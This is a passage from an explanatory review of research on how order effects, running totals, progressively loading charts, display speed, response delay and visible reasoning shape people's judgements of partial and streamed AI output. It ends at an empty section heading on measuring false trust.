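Real people may react differently to good and bad evidence, unlike the editor in the example, who is equally sensitive to both. *Negative Info Sticks* combines data from three earlier studies and two new experiments, and reports that negative items affected people's reactions to later positive items more than positive items affected their reactions to later negative ones. If that held for AI output, an early blunder would lower the reader's opinion of the good paragraphs after it more than early good work would soften their reaction to a later blunder.

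For estimating a quantity, the model uses a slightly different rule, in which people move their estimate some fraction of the way towards each new figure. Suppose a manager sees a separate failure rate for each batch of 200 tasks in the earlier test of 800 short tasks and 200 long ones. The rates are 5, 5, 5, 5 and then 40 percent. If she moves halfway towards each new figure, she ends at 22.5 percent. If she moves a tenth of the way, she ends at 8.5 percent. The correct average is 12 percent, which she would reach by moving a fifth of the way at the last step. The same rule can therefore produce recency or primacy, depending on how far she moves.

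### Judging along the way or at the end

The model predicts primacy when people become less sensitive to evidence as more of it arrives, perhaps because they are tired or think they have seen enough. Suppose the editor's sensitivity falls from 0.5 for the first paragraph to 0.1 for the second. She now ends at 0.611 if the good paragraph comes first and at 0.389 if the bad one does. In this example, primacy occurs when her sensitivity to the second paragraph is below about 0.38.

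The timing of the judgement also matters. In short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency if people judge after each item, but primacy if they judge only at the end, because they then start from the first item and combine everything after it into a single adjustment. They expected recency either way in complex tasks, because people struggle to hold many details in mind and fall back on updating their opinion as they go.

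Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), tested whether the order of evidence affects judgments of guilt. They gave 159 participants a summary of a criminal case, four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. About half rated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the others only after each set of four. Among those who rated it after every piece, the final rating averaged 67 percent when the prosecution evidence came last and 48 percent when the defence evidence came last. The order made no significant difference among the others.

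In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and then saw the whole second set at once. The final ratings were 60.7 percent with the prosecution last and 55.4 percent with the defence last, a difference that could be due to chance. So the recency effect in the first experiment seems to have come from judging the later evidence in small pieces. This contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks, since weighing eight pieces of legal evidence is complex. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a set of evidence together build a story from it, and that the story depends less on the order of the evidence.

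People also said how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, which let the researchers calculate what the ratings should have been. People who judged the evidence piece by piece came close to these predictions at every stage, so their updating was roughly consistent. The order of the evidence may have affected their ratings by changing how strong each piece seemed. People who judged whole sets were less consistent. When the defence evidence came second, their average rating was 50 percent, although their own answers implied 63 percent.

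Other theories predict a different pattern. Bond and colleagues cite the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park, who argued in 1986 that impressions formed while information is arriving tend to show primacy, whereas judgements made later from memory tend to show recency. The two theories divide up cases slightly differently, because someone can form an impression while reading without stating it, but they make conflicting predictions about a person reading a streamed answer. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, since studies of how people learn about cause and effect have found both primacy and recency, according to *Primacy in causal strength judgments*.

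If Qiao and Lagnado's results carry over to AI output, a reader who judges a streamed answer sentence by sentence will give the later sentences more weight. That helps when a model corrects itself near the end and hurts when it abandons a right answer. A reader who waits for the whole answer before judging it should be less sensitive to its order. But their participants read a fixed set of legal evidence and stopped to answer several questions after each piece, so they were probably reading more carefully than most people read a chatbot's reply.

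None of these theories describes someone who stops reading after the first paragraph and gives the later text no weight because they never saw it. Their early reliance can look like primacy in a log of decisions, even if they would have weighed the complete answer well.

### Why an early leader looks better

Running totals create a further problem because every update repeats the earlier results. Suppose two AI systems take the same test in five rounds, and a display shows each system's total after every round.

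| Round | System A: new points | System A: total | System B: new points | System B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The systems finish level. But a viewer who treats each total as a fresh piece of evidence has seen A ahead four times and B never. The totals on the screen average 7.6 for A and 4.4 for B, because points from the first round count in all five totals and points from the last round in only one.

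The latest figure in a running total already includes the earlier ones, so a careful viewer would ignore those. Hans Alves and André Mata found that the earlier figures still influence people's judgments, and called the effect cumulative redundancy bias. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they describe eight experiments with races, stock prices and sports seasons. When a winner had taken the lead early, participants judged it stronger and expected it to do better in future than a winner that took the lead late, even though the winning margin was the same. When a contest ended in a draw, they preferred the competitor that had been ahead for longer.

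Alves and Mata argue that the result alone defines success, so earlier standings shouldn't matter once it is known. That is too strict in some cases, because the course of a race can tell you something about the runners. If System B scored more in the last two rounds because its developers had just fixed a fault, those rounds are the better guide to its future performance. But then a viewer should prefer B, whereas the bias favours A.

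People do sometimes reason this way. In *Reversing the cumulative redundancy bias to demonstrate metacognitive flexibility in cue utilization* (2023), Grüning, Alves and colleagues varied how steeply competitors' scores rose. Participants judged the trailing competitor to be better when it was catching up fast and they were paying attention to the trend. System B might well benefit from this, since it scores seven of its ten points in the last two rounds.

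Asking for an opinion after every update doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Why leading is (almost) as important as winning* reports another set of four experiments, which tracked people's impressions step by step and varied the length of the contest. The bias was robust, and the best explanation was that the repeated standings had a cumulative effect. Qiao and Lagnado, by contrast, found a recency effect with step-by-step judgements. Each new piece of evidence in their experiment was separate from the last, whereas each update to a running total includes the earlier results.

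### Suspicion of a late reversal

Vote counts on election night are running totals that millions of people watch. *Stop the Count!* (Vaz, Ingendahl and colleagues, 2025) describes seven studies of how these totals affect belief in fraud. According to Ruhr University Bochum, each study was conducted online in the summer of 2024 with about 200 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States.

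The first study used an invented school election between Peter and Robert, which Peter always won by the same margin. *A common cognitive bias is fueling distrust in election outcomes* (Petrova, 2025) reports that participants rated Peter more highly if he had led from the start. If he took the lead only with the last ballots, they thought Robert was the better candidate.

The fourth study used the real count from the state of Georgia in the 2020 US presidential election, disguised as an election in Eastern Europe. People saw ten updates. One group saw them in roughly the order in which the votes had come in, so the eventual winner was behind until the last update. The other group saw the count as it would have looked in reverse, with the winner ahead throughout. These are five of the ten updates:

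| Real order: votes counted | Winner's share | Reverse order: votes counted | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 47.9% | 7% | 70.1% |
| 45% | 41.9% | 39% | 60.0% |
| 71% | 45.1% | 68% | 53.7% |
| 93% | 48.7% | 89% | 50.4% |
| 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 50.1% |

Everyone then read rumours that the count had been rigged, which officials denied. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who had seen the late lead rated manipulation 1.04 points more likely than people who had seen the early lead. They also rated it 1.31 points more likely that the wrong candidate had won.

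These results have held up well. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns recent psychology experiments, repeated the fourth study with 364 people and found differences of 1.14 and 1.41 points (*Report #14*). Garro and Ortega (2026) reran the analysis of all seven studies from the original data and found only one minor discrepancy (*A comment on 'Stop the Count!'*).

The averages don't show how many people were affected, because each participant saw only one of the two counts. A difference of about one point could mean that many people became slightly more suspicious or that a few became much more so. Clearer Thinking also points out that who was leading wasn't the only difference between the counts, since the race looked fairly close throughout one and only towards the end of the other. A later study in the series found a similar effect using almost the same sequence of figures for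 both groups, which makes the closeness of the race a less likely explanation.

The votes in the late reversal did not arrive in random order. In Georgia, rural counties tended to report early, and many counties left postal votes until last. If the order had been random, a candidate with 41.9 percent after 45 percent of the count could hardly have finished on 50.1. Even in a town with only 1,000 voters, the change would be nearly five standard errors. A shift that large might seem to justify some suspicion. But the reversed count, in which the winner's share fell by about 10 points after 39 percent of the votes were in, was just as far from random and aroused less suspicion. People therefore seem to have reacted more to the change of leader than to the size of the shift.

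In all but the fifth of these studies, people gave their opinion after the count was complete. In the fifth, the count stopped just short of the end, when one candidate had just overtaken the long-time leader. Petrova reports that people who saw the real order already thought manipulation in favour of the new leader was more likely. This is the closest any of the seven studies comes to measuring a reaction to partial output, though it did not ask people to make a decision.

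In the sixth study, some participants learned that the lead had changed because the count began in rural areas where the loser was more popular. This reduced suspicion but did not remove it. In the seventh, the researchers told Americans that the count was for the race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to suspect fraud in Biden's favour, but a late lead for Biden increased that suspicion in both parties.

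A dashboard for an AI system could plausibly provoke the same reaction. If one model leads another for most of a test and then falls behind on the long tasks at the end, the team might suspect a scoring fault when the order of the tasks caused the change. But the people in these studies weren't watching AI results, and elections have a history of fraud allegations that a software test lacks.

### Confidence without accuracy

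Anchors can be visual as well as numerical. In *Investigating Effects of Visual Anchors on Decision-Making about Misinformation*, Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues (2019) asked 94 people, mostly master's students, to decide which of eight Twitter accounts were real news outlets and which spread misinformation. Participants used a tool with several linked displays, including a network of which accounts mentioned each other and a chart of the language each account used. Before starting, some watched a training video that demonstrated both of these displays, some watched one that covered only a single display, and the rest watched no video.

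People who had watched a video were more confident but no more accurate. *Anchored in a Data Storm* (Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues, 2018), an earlier write-up, gives the averages. The two groups without a video were right 69 and 73 percent of the time, with average confidence of about 74 percent. The two groups who saw both displays were right 70 and 72 percent of the time, with average confidence of about 82 percent. People who saw a video about the network alone had the lowest accuracy, 61 percent, but the groups were so small that this could be chance.

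The order of the two displays in the video made little difference to accuracy or confidence. This is evidence against the idea that whatever comes first has the most influence, at least when people then spend half an hour exploring the data. According to the 2018 version, the researchers ran the study in two rounds, two months apart, with different conditions in each, so comparisons between the single-display groups and the others may partly reflect differences between the students in each round. The data in the tool were also complete from the start, so nobody was reacting to an early figure.

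Experiments on the order in which people see an AI system's right and wrong answers have likewise used finished outputs. In 2021, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues gave people a tool that recognised activities in videos, and varied whether they saw its strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first made more mistakes by following it when it was wrong. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated what the tool could do. This looks like primacy, but it concerns people's opinion of the system across many answers. Someone who has learned to trust a tool may be quicker to act on the first line of its next answer, but the experiment didn't test that.

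Whether people see the AI's answer before they form their own also matters. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Their own first reading had also become an anchor, so they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but ignored some of its good advice.

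## Decisions made from charts that are still loading

Researchers have measured decisions on partial results most directly with progressive visualizations, which are charts that update as a computer processes more data. Participants in the election studies, by contrast, watched a count change but had no decision to make. In the best of the visualization experiments, people decide when they have seen enough, and the software times them. The charts show averages and totals from a growing sample of a database rather than text from a language model, so these experiments did not measure reactions to partial AI output.

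The first results were mostly encouraging. *Progressive Analytics* (2016) describes a 2012 study by Danyel Fisher and colleagues, in which professional analysts watched running averages with confidence intervals. The analysts could decide early, though they still found the intervals hard to interpret. In a 2014 study by Michael Glueck and colleagues, people searched for features in charts of measurements over time. They were faster when the charts loaded gradually, especially at finding broad features, which loaded first.

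### Exploring data without waiting

In *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis*, Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues (2017) asked 24 students to explore three datasets, about cars, wines and the US census. Each student used three versions of the same software. In the instant version, complete charts appeared in a fraction of a second. In the delayed version, a loading animation ran for 6 or 12 seconds before the chart appeared. The progressive version immediately showed a chart based on 1,000 of the 10,000 records, then updated it nine times, completing it after the same 6 or 12 seconds.

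The students had up to 12 minutes with each version and said aloud anything they found interesting. The researchers counted each separate observation, such as that France produces more wines than the United States, as an insight. They also logged what the students did with the charts.

| | Instant | Progressive | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights per minute | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Share of all possible charts viewed per minute | 1.55% | 1.31% | 0.85% |
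| Selections within a chart per minute | 4.64 | 2.11 | 1.19 |
| Requests left to run until the chart was complete | 100% | 46% | 56% |

Students had 27 percent more insights per minute with progressive charts than with delayed ones, although the complete results took equally long to arrive. The differences between progressive and instant charts could be due to chance, except for how often students selected part of a chart. Selecting part of one chart highlighted the same records in the others, which made them all reload, and students did this less than half as often when reloading took time.

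The last row shows that 54 percent of requests in the progressive version ended before the chart was complete, compared with 44 percent in the delayed version, where the students had seen only a loading animation. Some students probably left a progressive chart because it had already answered their question, and others because they could tell it was the wrong chart. Both groups relied on a chart before it was finished. The first risked forming a false belief from a poor estimate, while the second risked missing something that only the finished chart would have shown.

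Some students did wait for several updates when a chart was changing a lot, and one put off drawing a conclusion because an error bar stretched across the whole graph. A few saw advantages in the delayed version. One felt more confident knowing that the chart was based on a lot of data, and another used the wait to think.

Turkay and colleagues say this study validated the idea that progressive systems help people with long-lasting cognitive tasks. The study supports that idea for the pace of exploration. But the researchers who ran it did not check whether the insights were true, so they can't say how many of the extra ones were mistakes. They also shuffled the records, which protected the students from a biased order.

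False insights are a concern because anyone who looks through enough charts will find some patterns that are due to chance. Zgraggen's later thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, reports experimental evidence that visual analysis tools may inflate the share of false discoveries. Progressive charts could add to the problem by letting people look at more charts in the same time.

*Steering the Craft* (2017) reports another user study of early decisions, made with a progressive tool for exploring Twitter data. Users sometimes gave partial answers and often lacked confidence in their decisions, according to a summary in *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Progressive Visualization* (Procopio, Mosca and colleagues, 2021).

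### Four biases put to the test

Procopio and colleagues did check people's answers. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a question, pressed a start button, watched a chart of five bars that updated every second, and pressed stop when ready to answer. The chart took 120 seconds to settle. Participants didn't know this, and none waited that long.

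Some questions were about a single bar ("How many parts were sold for Part D?"), some required adding or comparing two bars, and the hardest involved finding the highest or lowest of all five. Each bar had a shaded band for its 95 percent confidence interval, in a darker blue when the estimate was more precise. (A pilot with 26 people found no significant difference between these bands and ordinary error bars, but only a large difference would have shown up in so small a group.)

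The team tested four biases that Luana Micallef and colleagues had listed in 2019 as possible dangers of progressive charts. They altered the data to test the first two. For the other two, they gave people controls and inferred the bias from how people used the controls.

| Bias | How the team tested it | People | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty: misjudging how reliable a partial result is | Made the bars and bands fluctuate by different amounts | 352 | No effect | Longer only when finding the highest or lowest of strongly fluctuating bars |
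| Illusion: seeing a pattern that isn't in the full data | Showed misleading bars for five seconds | 216 | Lower on all three kinds of question | Longer when finding the highest or lowest bar |
| Control: steering the computation badly | Let people speed up or stop the sampling for each bar | 33 | No clear effect | Longer for people who used the controls |
| Anchoring: relying too much on earlier information | Stated last year's result, then watched how people used the controls | 133 | No effect | Longer for people who used the controls, anchored or not |

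### Harmless noise and harmful patterns

Procopio and colleagues expected that more fluctuation would make people slower, less accurate and less confident. They varied the bars by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent around the correct value and varied the bands separately, which gave 16 combinations. People took about ten seconds on average. Greater fluctuation did not lower their accuracy or confidence, and it slowed them only when they had to track all five bars. The researchers suggest that people averaged each bar's movements by eye and largely ignored the length of the band.

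Averaging the updates works unusually well in this experiment because each update was a new value from a fixed range around the correct one. If the values were spread evenly over a range of plus or minus 20 percent, a single reading would typically be off by 11.5 percent, but the average of ten readings by only 3.7 percent. In a real running estimate, the latest figure already includes the earlier data, so someone who averages the last ten figures gives too much weight to the oldest records. People may therefore cope less well with fluctuations in a real running estimate.

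False patterns were much more damaging. One group saw an ordinary sequence of updates, while the other four saw misleading bars for five seconds, starting 0, 5, 10 or 15 seconds into the sequence. Accuracy differed significantly between the groups on all three kinds of question, and error rates reached 40 to 50 percent in some cases.

The paper's introduction places the greatest harm around the time people made their decisions, while the results section places it early in the sequence, with less harm from later patterns. These descriptions are compatible because average answer times were between 10 and 20 seconds. A pattern that appeared after 5 seconds was early in a two-minute sequence but shortly before many people answered.

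Patterns that began later may have done less harm because some people answered before they appeared. Someone who answered after 12 seconds, for example, never saw a pattern that began at 15. Procopio and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference between patterns starting at 5 and at 10 seconds, since the average answer came after 10 seconds. But many people could have answered sooner than the average. The team's accuracy tests compared all five groups at once, so they show that the groups differed but not how the time windows rank. That ranking comes from a graph of the averages.

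People who saw a false pattern after 5 seconds took longer to find the highest or lowest bar than people who saw none. False patterns also lowered confidence on the two harder kinds of question. The team had predicted no effect on speed or confidence, which would make sense if people took the misleading bars at face value. Some participants may instead have noticed that the earlier and later versions of the chart conflicted, without working out which to believe.

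In real systems, false patterns often come from uneven sampling. Databases tend to store similar records close together, so the first block a program reads may differ from the rest. A single extreme value can also create a false pattern in a small sample.

### Using the controls

In the control experiment, people could use buttons under each bar to set its sampling to off, normal or high. For a question about Part D, the best strategy was to set Part D to high and turn the others off. For questions about the highest or lowest bar, which involved all five bars, it was best to leave the controls alone. People used the controls in 80 percent of trials about one bar and 83 percent of those about two. They also used them in 45 percent of trials about all five, where it didn't help.

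Procopio and colleagues write that participants showed control bias about 70 percent of the time. That figure is almost exactly the average of the three percentages above, which count any use of the controls. On two of the three kinds of question, using the controls was the right choice, so 70 percent overstates how often people steered badly.

People who used the controls took longer, were slightly more confident (3.2 compared with 3.1 on a four-point scale) and were about as accurate as those who didn't. Some of the extra time must have been spent pressing buttons. People also chose whether to use the controls, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

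The anchoring experiment added background to each question, for example "Part A was sold the fewest in 2017. Did it in 2018?" The researchers counted a trial as anchored if the person sped up the sampling only for the part mentioned or slowed it for all the others. This happened in 49 of 798 trials, or 6 percent. Those trials took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 23.1 seconds when people used the controls in other ways and 10.3 seconds when they didn't use them. The delay therefore seems to come from using the controls in general rather than from anchoring.

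Accuracy was 89.8 percent in the anchored trials, 93.7 percent with other steering and 90.4 percent with none, and these differences could be due to chance. There were only 49 anchored trials, with five mistakes, so the comparison could detect only a large effect. The researchers also would not have counted a trial as anchored if someone thought about last year's result without touching a button.

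The answers are better evidence of whether last year's result pulled people towards "yes". If it had, they should have made more mistakes when the right answer was "no", but they were right 93.2 percent of the time when it was "no" and 87.5 percent when it was "yes". The questions may not have been equally hard, but there is no sign of a strong pull. The anchor was also a fact about another year rather than a partial result, so the false-pattern experiment is a closer test of whether early figures have a lasting effect.

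### What the time savings cost

Across all four experiments, people answered in about 14 seconds on average, 88 percent less time than the chart took to settle. The average error was 11 percent for questions about one bar, 14 percent for two bars and 10 percent for all five. Procopio and colleagues call this a reduction in accuracy of roughly 10 to 15 percent. But nobody answered from a finished chart for comparison, and some of the mistakes, such as misreading the scale, would probably have happened anyway.

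The pay made it sensible to hurry, since each correct answer earned a bonus of 25 cents. Even if waiting another 106 seconds had removed a 10 percent chance of error, it would have earned people only 2.5 cents on average, or about 85 cents an hour. People might wait much longer if a mistake wasted an hour of their work. In *Progressive Visualization for Big Data Exploratory Analysis*, Procopio (2021) argues that fast responses are not necessarily the ultimate goal if a system can help people make better decisions.

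### Error bars and recent history

*Studying Early Decision Making with Progressive Bar Charts* (Patil, Richer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chart design affects early decisions. Participants compared the averages of four columns of data while the bars updated every second. The charts showed plain bars, bars with 95 percent confidence intervals, bars with their recent history, or bars with both. In the history designs, earlier values stay on the screen as fainter bars to the left of the current one. If an estimate has been jumping around, the tops of these bars are uneven, which a viewer can see without knowing any statistics.

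Across three realistic data distributions, people were right 92 percent of the time after seeing only 18 percent of the data, regardless of the design. Recent history alone worked about as well as confidence intervals alone, and participants' comments showed a preference for the history designs. (Assor and colleagues, whose team shares a member with this one, describe what appears to be the same study as finding two of the four designs effective. That is hard to square with a result that held for all four.)

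If the full computation takes ten minutes at a steady pace, someone who decides when it is 18 percent complete saves 8.2 minutes and has an 8 percent chance of being wrong. Assuming people would always read the finished chart correctly, waiting is worthwhile only if a mistake would set them back more than about 100 minutes.

Confidence intervals are the standard way to show how far an estimate might still move, so it is surprising that they did not help more. People may use them only as a rough warning. The student waited because of a huge error bar, whereas Procopio's participants seem to have paid little attention to smaller differences. Or the comparisons may have been easy enough to make without the intervals.

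Intervals can also mislead people. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared confidence intervals, which show how precisely an average has been estimated, with prediction intervals, which show how widely individual results vary. Participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw prediction intervals. Suppose a tutoring course raises test scores by 5 points on average, and individual gains have a standard deviation of 15. With 900 pupils, the confidence interval is about 5 plus or minus 1, while the prediction interval is about 5 plus or minus 29. Someone who sees only the confidence interval may think that nearly every pupil gains between 4 and 6 points. A loading chart might strengthen this impression, because the confidence interval shrinks as more data arrive, but the study tested only finished charts.

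A chart can also show many more of its earlier estimates. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) presents a tool for rerunning one analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices, such as which outliers to exclude. It plots the running average as a line from the start of the computation, with a 95 percent band around it. Users can go ahead before the computation finishes, once the line is steady and the band is narrow and excludes zero. The full line makes a slow drift easier to spot than a few faded bars would, but people who keep checking until the band excludes zero face the usual higher risk of a false alarm.

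### Data that would break the 18 percent result

The figure of 18 percent is not a general threshold, because precision depends mainly on the number of records rather than their share of the total. Imagine two columns with final averages of 50 and 52, each with a standard deviation of 20. In a table of 1,000 rows, 18 percent is 180 rows, and there is about a 15 percent chance that the columns will be in the wrong order at that point. In a table of 100,000 rows, 18 percent is 18,000, and the chance is practically zero. (Both figures assume that the rows arrive in random order and that the columns vary independently.)

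Comparisons between close values need far more data, and a biased order can make any of the four designs misleading. Rare, extreme values are a problem even when the order is random. Suppose a company compares 10,000 deliveries by each of two firms. Firm B costs 15 dollars every time. Firm A costs 10 dollars, except for five lost shipments that cost 20,000 dollars each, which brings its average to about 20 dollars. After 18 percent of the deliveries have loaded, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the five has appeared. In that case, the chart shows Firm A at exactly 10 dollars, with no variation. The confidence interval has no width and the recent history is flat, so both additions to the chart would make the manager more confident in the wrong ranking.

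Zgraggen and colleagues warn that a progressive chart may take a long time to show findings that depend on outliers or small subsets. To show them sooner, a designer needs to use prior knowledge, for example by processing the largest bills in billing data first and reporting them separately.

### From charts to written answers

Running estimates from AI systems most closely resemble these charts. An AI system that labels customer reviews could show its running percentage with a confidence interval or a few faded bars, and people would probably read it much as they read the charts in the experiments. But the interval would cover only sampling error. If half of the reviews are positive and the system mislabels a tenth of the negative ones as positive, the interval will shrink to zero by the last review while the figure settles at 55 percent, five points too high.

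A half-written answer usually can't come with a margin of error, because its first paragraph is not a random sample of the whole. A reader can't treat words like "probably" as a measured margin, because they are part of the model's output. A chart can also show that 18 percent of the data has been processed, but someone reading a streamed reply doesn't know how much is still to come.

The false-pattern experiment is probably the most relevant to text, because a confident but wrong first sentence resembles a misleading set of bars more than it resembles random fluctuation. If so, readers might cope well with a reply that keeps changing but badly with one that is briefly and clearly wrong. However, Procopio's participants had instructions and a practice task that explained how the chart would change, and chatbot users normally get neither.

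When a chart is corrected, the right value replaces the wrong one in the same place, so anyone still watching sees it. In append-only text, the wrong sentence stays at the top and the correction appears further down, where a reader may miss it even with the window still open.

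## How streamed text, waiting time and visible reasoning affect acceptance

Several experiments with text from language models have varied how fast a reply appears, how long people wait for it, or how much of the model's reasoning they see. Most collected people's judgements after the output was complete, so they are fairly good evidence of how the way a reply arrives affects people's opinion of it, but weak evidence of what people do while the text is still arriving.

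### Display speed

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine they were writing fiction for a blog or documents for a tourist agency. After reading each of ten unfinished passages, participants pressed a button and watched an AI continuation appear in red. The researchers prepared all the text in advance with GPT-4 and paired passages with display styles at random. A questionnaire appeared once each continuation was complete.

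In three of the styles, the text ran forwards at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. The slowest is slightly faster than a person can type, the middle one is slightly faster than most people read, and the fastest is about as fast as a quick commercial model generates text. A continuation of 100 words would take about 38 seconds, 10 seconds and 1 second respectively. In the other two styles, the letters appeared at 600 words a minute but from the end backwards or in random order. These are the average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2:

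| | 160 words a minute | 600 | 6,000 | Backwards | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Seems like a human | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Trustworthy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Would use it | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

People found the middle speed most comfortable and also rated its text highest for quality. The researchers had predicted no difference in quality because speed did not change the text. The effect on quality ratings was small. Display style accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in those ratings, compared with 19 percent for comfort, and the middle and fastest speeds were only 0.14 points apart. The gap between the middle and slowest speeds was even smaller. The researchers list it as significant, but a rough calculation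 from the published averages and spreads suggests it could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also report that speed is correlated with trustworthiness, but people's trust in the tool and willingness to use it did not differ significantly across the three forward speeds. Both ratings dropped only when the text appeared backwards or in random order, which no ordinary chatbot does. So the study gives no good reason to think that changing the speed of a normal stream affects how much people trust it.

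Some people did draw conclusions from the speed. One wrote that slow text gives "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which leads people to assume the text is accurate. Others found the slow text more detailed or the randomly paced text more creative, although they had read a different passage at each speed.

Many participants also described reading along as the text appeared, and preferred whichever speed let them keep up. In an older study of computer terminals by Tombaugh and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues cite, people understood more at 30 characters a second (about 300 words a minute) than at 15 or 960. They did not understand more at 30 than at 120.

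If someone decides after reading the first sentence of a 100-word passage, most of the text has yet to appear at 600 words a minute, but all of it is already on screen at 6,000. The experiment can't show whether people decided sooner at one speed than another, because they only rated the text and imagined using the tool, without having to accept or reject anything.

### Waiting for the first word

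For decades, designers of interactive software treated every delay as a drawback. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual guidelines: a response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within a second preserves the user's flow of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. Web searchers prefer to click on pages that load faster, even when the content is identical.

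Studies disagree about whether a delay makes people trust an algorithm more. In earlier studies that Tan and colleagues cite, people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate or trustworthy, apparently because they took the delay as a sign of deliberation. Users of image generators sometimes rated the same picture higher when it took longer to appear. Yet in 2020, Emir Efendić and colleagues reported that people considered slow predictions less accurate than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but more accurate when they came from a person. People may take a delay as a sign of effort if the task seems hard, but as a sign of a fault if it seems easy for a computer.

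Tan and colleagues tested delay with a working chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They assigned 240 people to a time to first token of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The software held back each reply until the assigned time, then released the text at 25 tokens a second in every group, so the longer waits gave the model no extra time to reason. Each person completed three tasks and then rated the chatbot once. Half of the groups created something, such as a slogan, and the other half gave advice, such as comments on a friend's plan to change careers.

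| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |
| Rated thoughtfulness (1–7) | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People who waited 9 or 20 seconds found the replies more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds. The 9-second group also rated the replies more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 compared with 6.19), though the 20-second group did not differ significantly from either. Trust in the information, the number of requests and how often people copied and pasted text did not change.

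The evidence is stronger for thoughtfulness than for usefulness. Testing seven ratings makes a chance finding more likely, and a strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. The result for thoughtfulness is right at that threshold, while the one for usefulness, at 0.028, is above it. The team also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 percent longer than intended. This rule allowed an extra four seconds in the slowest group but only 0.4 seconds in the fastest.

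Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45 percent wrote that it made little or no difference, and 31 percent took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing. About 14 percent suspected a technical problem. One person in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had cut out.

It isn't surprising that behaviour stayed the same. People sent five or six requests in total, so waiting 20 seconds for each instead of 2 added less than two minutes of waiting in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. Twelve people did describe changing how they used the chatbot in response to the wait, for example by putting more into each request, and seven of them were in the slowest group.

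Average trust was also between 5.8 and 6.2 out of 7 in every group, which left little room for it to rise. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether people who waited longer became more likely to accept mistakes. The safest reading is that an artificial delay can make a reply seem more thought out without making people use it differently. Whether a deliberate wait can serve as a safeguard is a separate design question.

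### Reasoning at once, late or on request

Many products now show some of the model's reasoning during longer waits. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when the reasoning appears. They asked 68 people to enter factual questions and decide whether to accept the AI's answers. The group that saw the reasoning together with the answer accepted 89 percent of answers, the group that saw it after a short delay accepted 95 percent, and the group that had to press a button to see it accepted 88 percent. These differences were not significant.

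With only about 23 people in each group, that result does not rule out a substantial effect. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent interval for the difference in acceptance between the delayed and on-request groups would run from about −2 to 16 percentage points, so delaying the reasoning might reduce acceptance slightly or raise it substantially. The researchers had calculated that 48 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. But each person saw only one format, so comparisons between formats are much less sensitive than comparisons between the versions that everyone saw.

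The other comparisons did show differences. Each person saw both sound and flawed reasoning, each paired with a statement of certainty, a statement of doubt, or neither, making six combinations. The statement was a single sentence at the end, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question." People accepted 96 percent of answers with a statement of certainty, 91 percent with neither, and 84 percent with a statement of doubt. Their confidence in their own decisions also rose from 5.31 out of 7 with doubt to 5.96 with certainty.

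The researchers added these statements regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so a more confident sentence wasn't evidence of a better answer. Many participants nevertheless wrote that signs of uncertainty helped them decide how much to trust the AI, although following those signs couldn't have helped in this experiment.

People accepted 94 percent of answers with sound reasoning and 86 percent with flawed reasoning. The second figure doesn't necessarily show overreliance, because an answer with flawed reasoning could still be correct. In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Both versions answer correctly that it isn't, but the flawed one first places Miami in California. Accepting that answer was correct, so anyone who rejected it because of the reasoning made a mistake.

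Flawed reasoning can therefore cost people a right answer. Several participants described becoming wary when the reasoning and answer didn't match, even if the answer seemed right. That is sensible when they can't check the answer any other way. (Sun and colleagues also state that incorrect reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning, but their design had no condition without reasoning, only one that hid it behind a button.)

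### Measuring false trust

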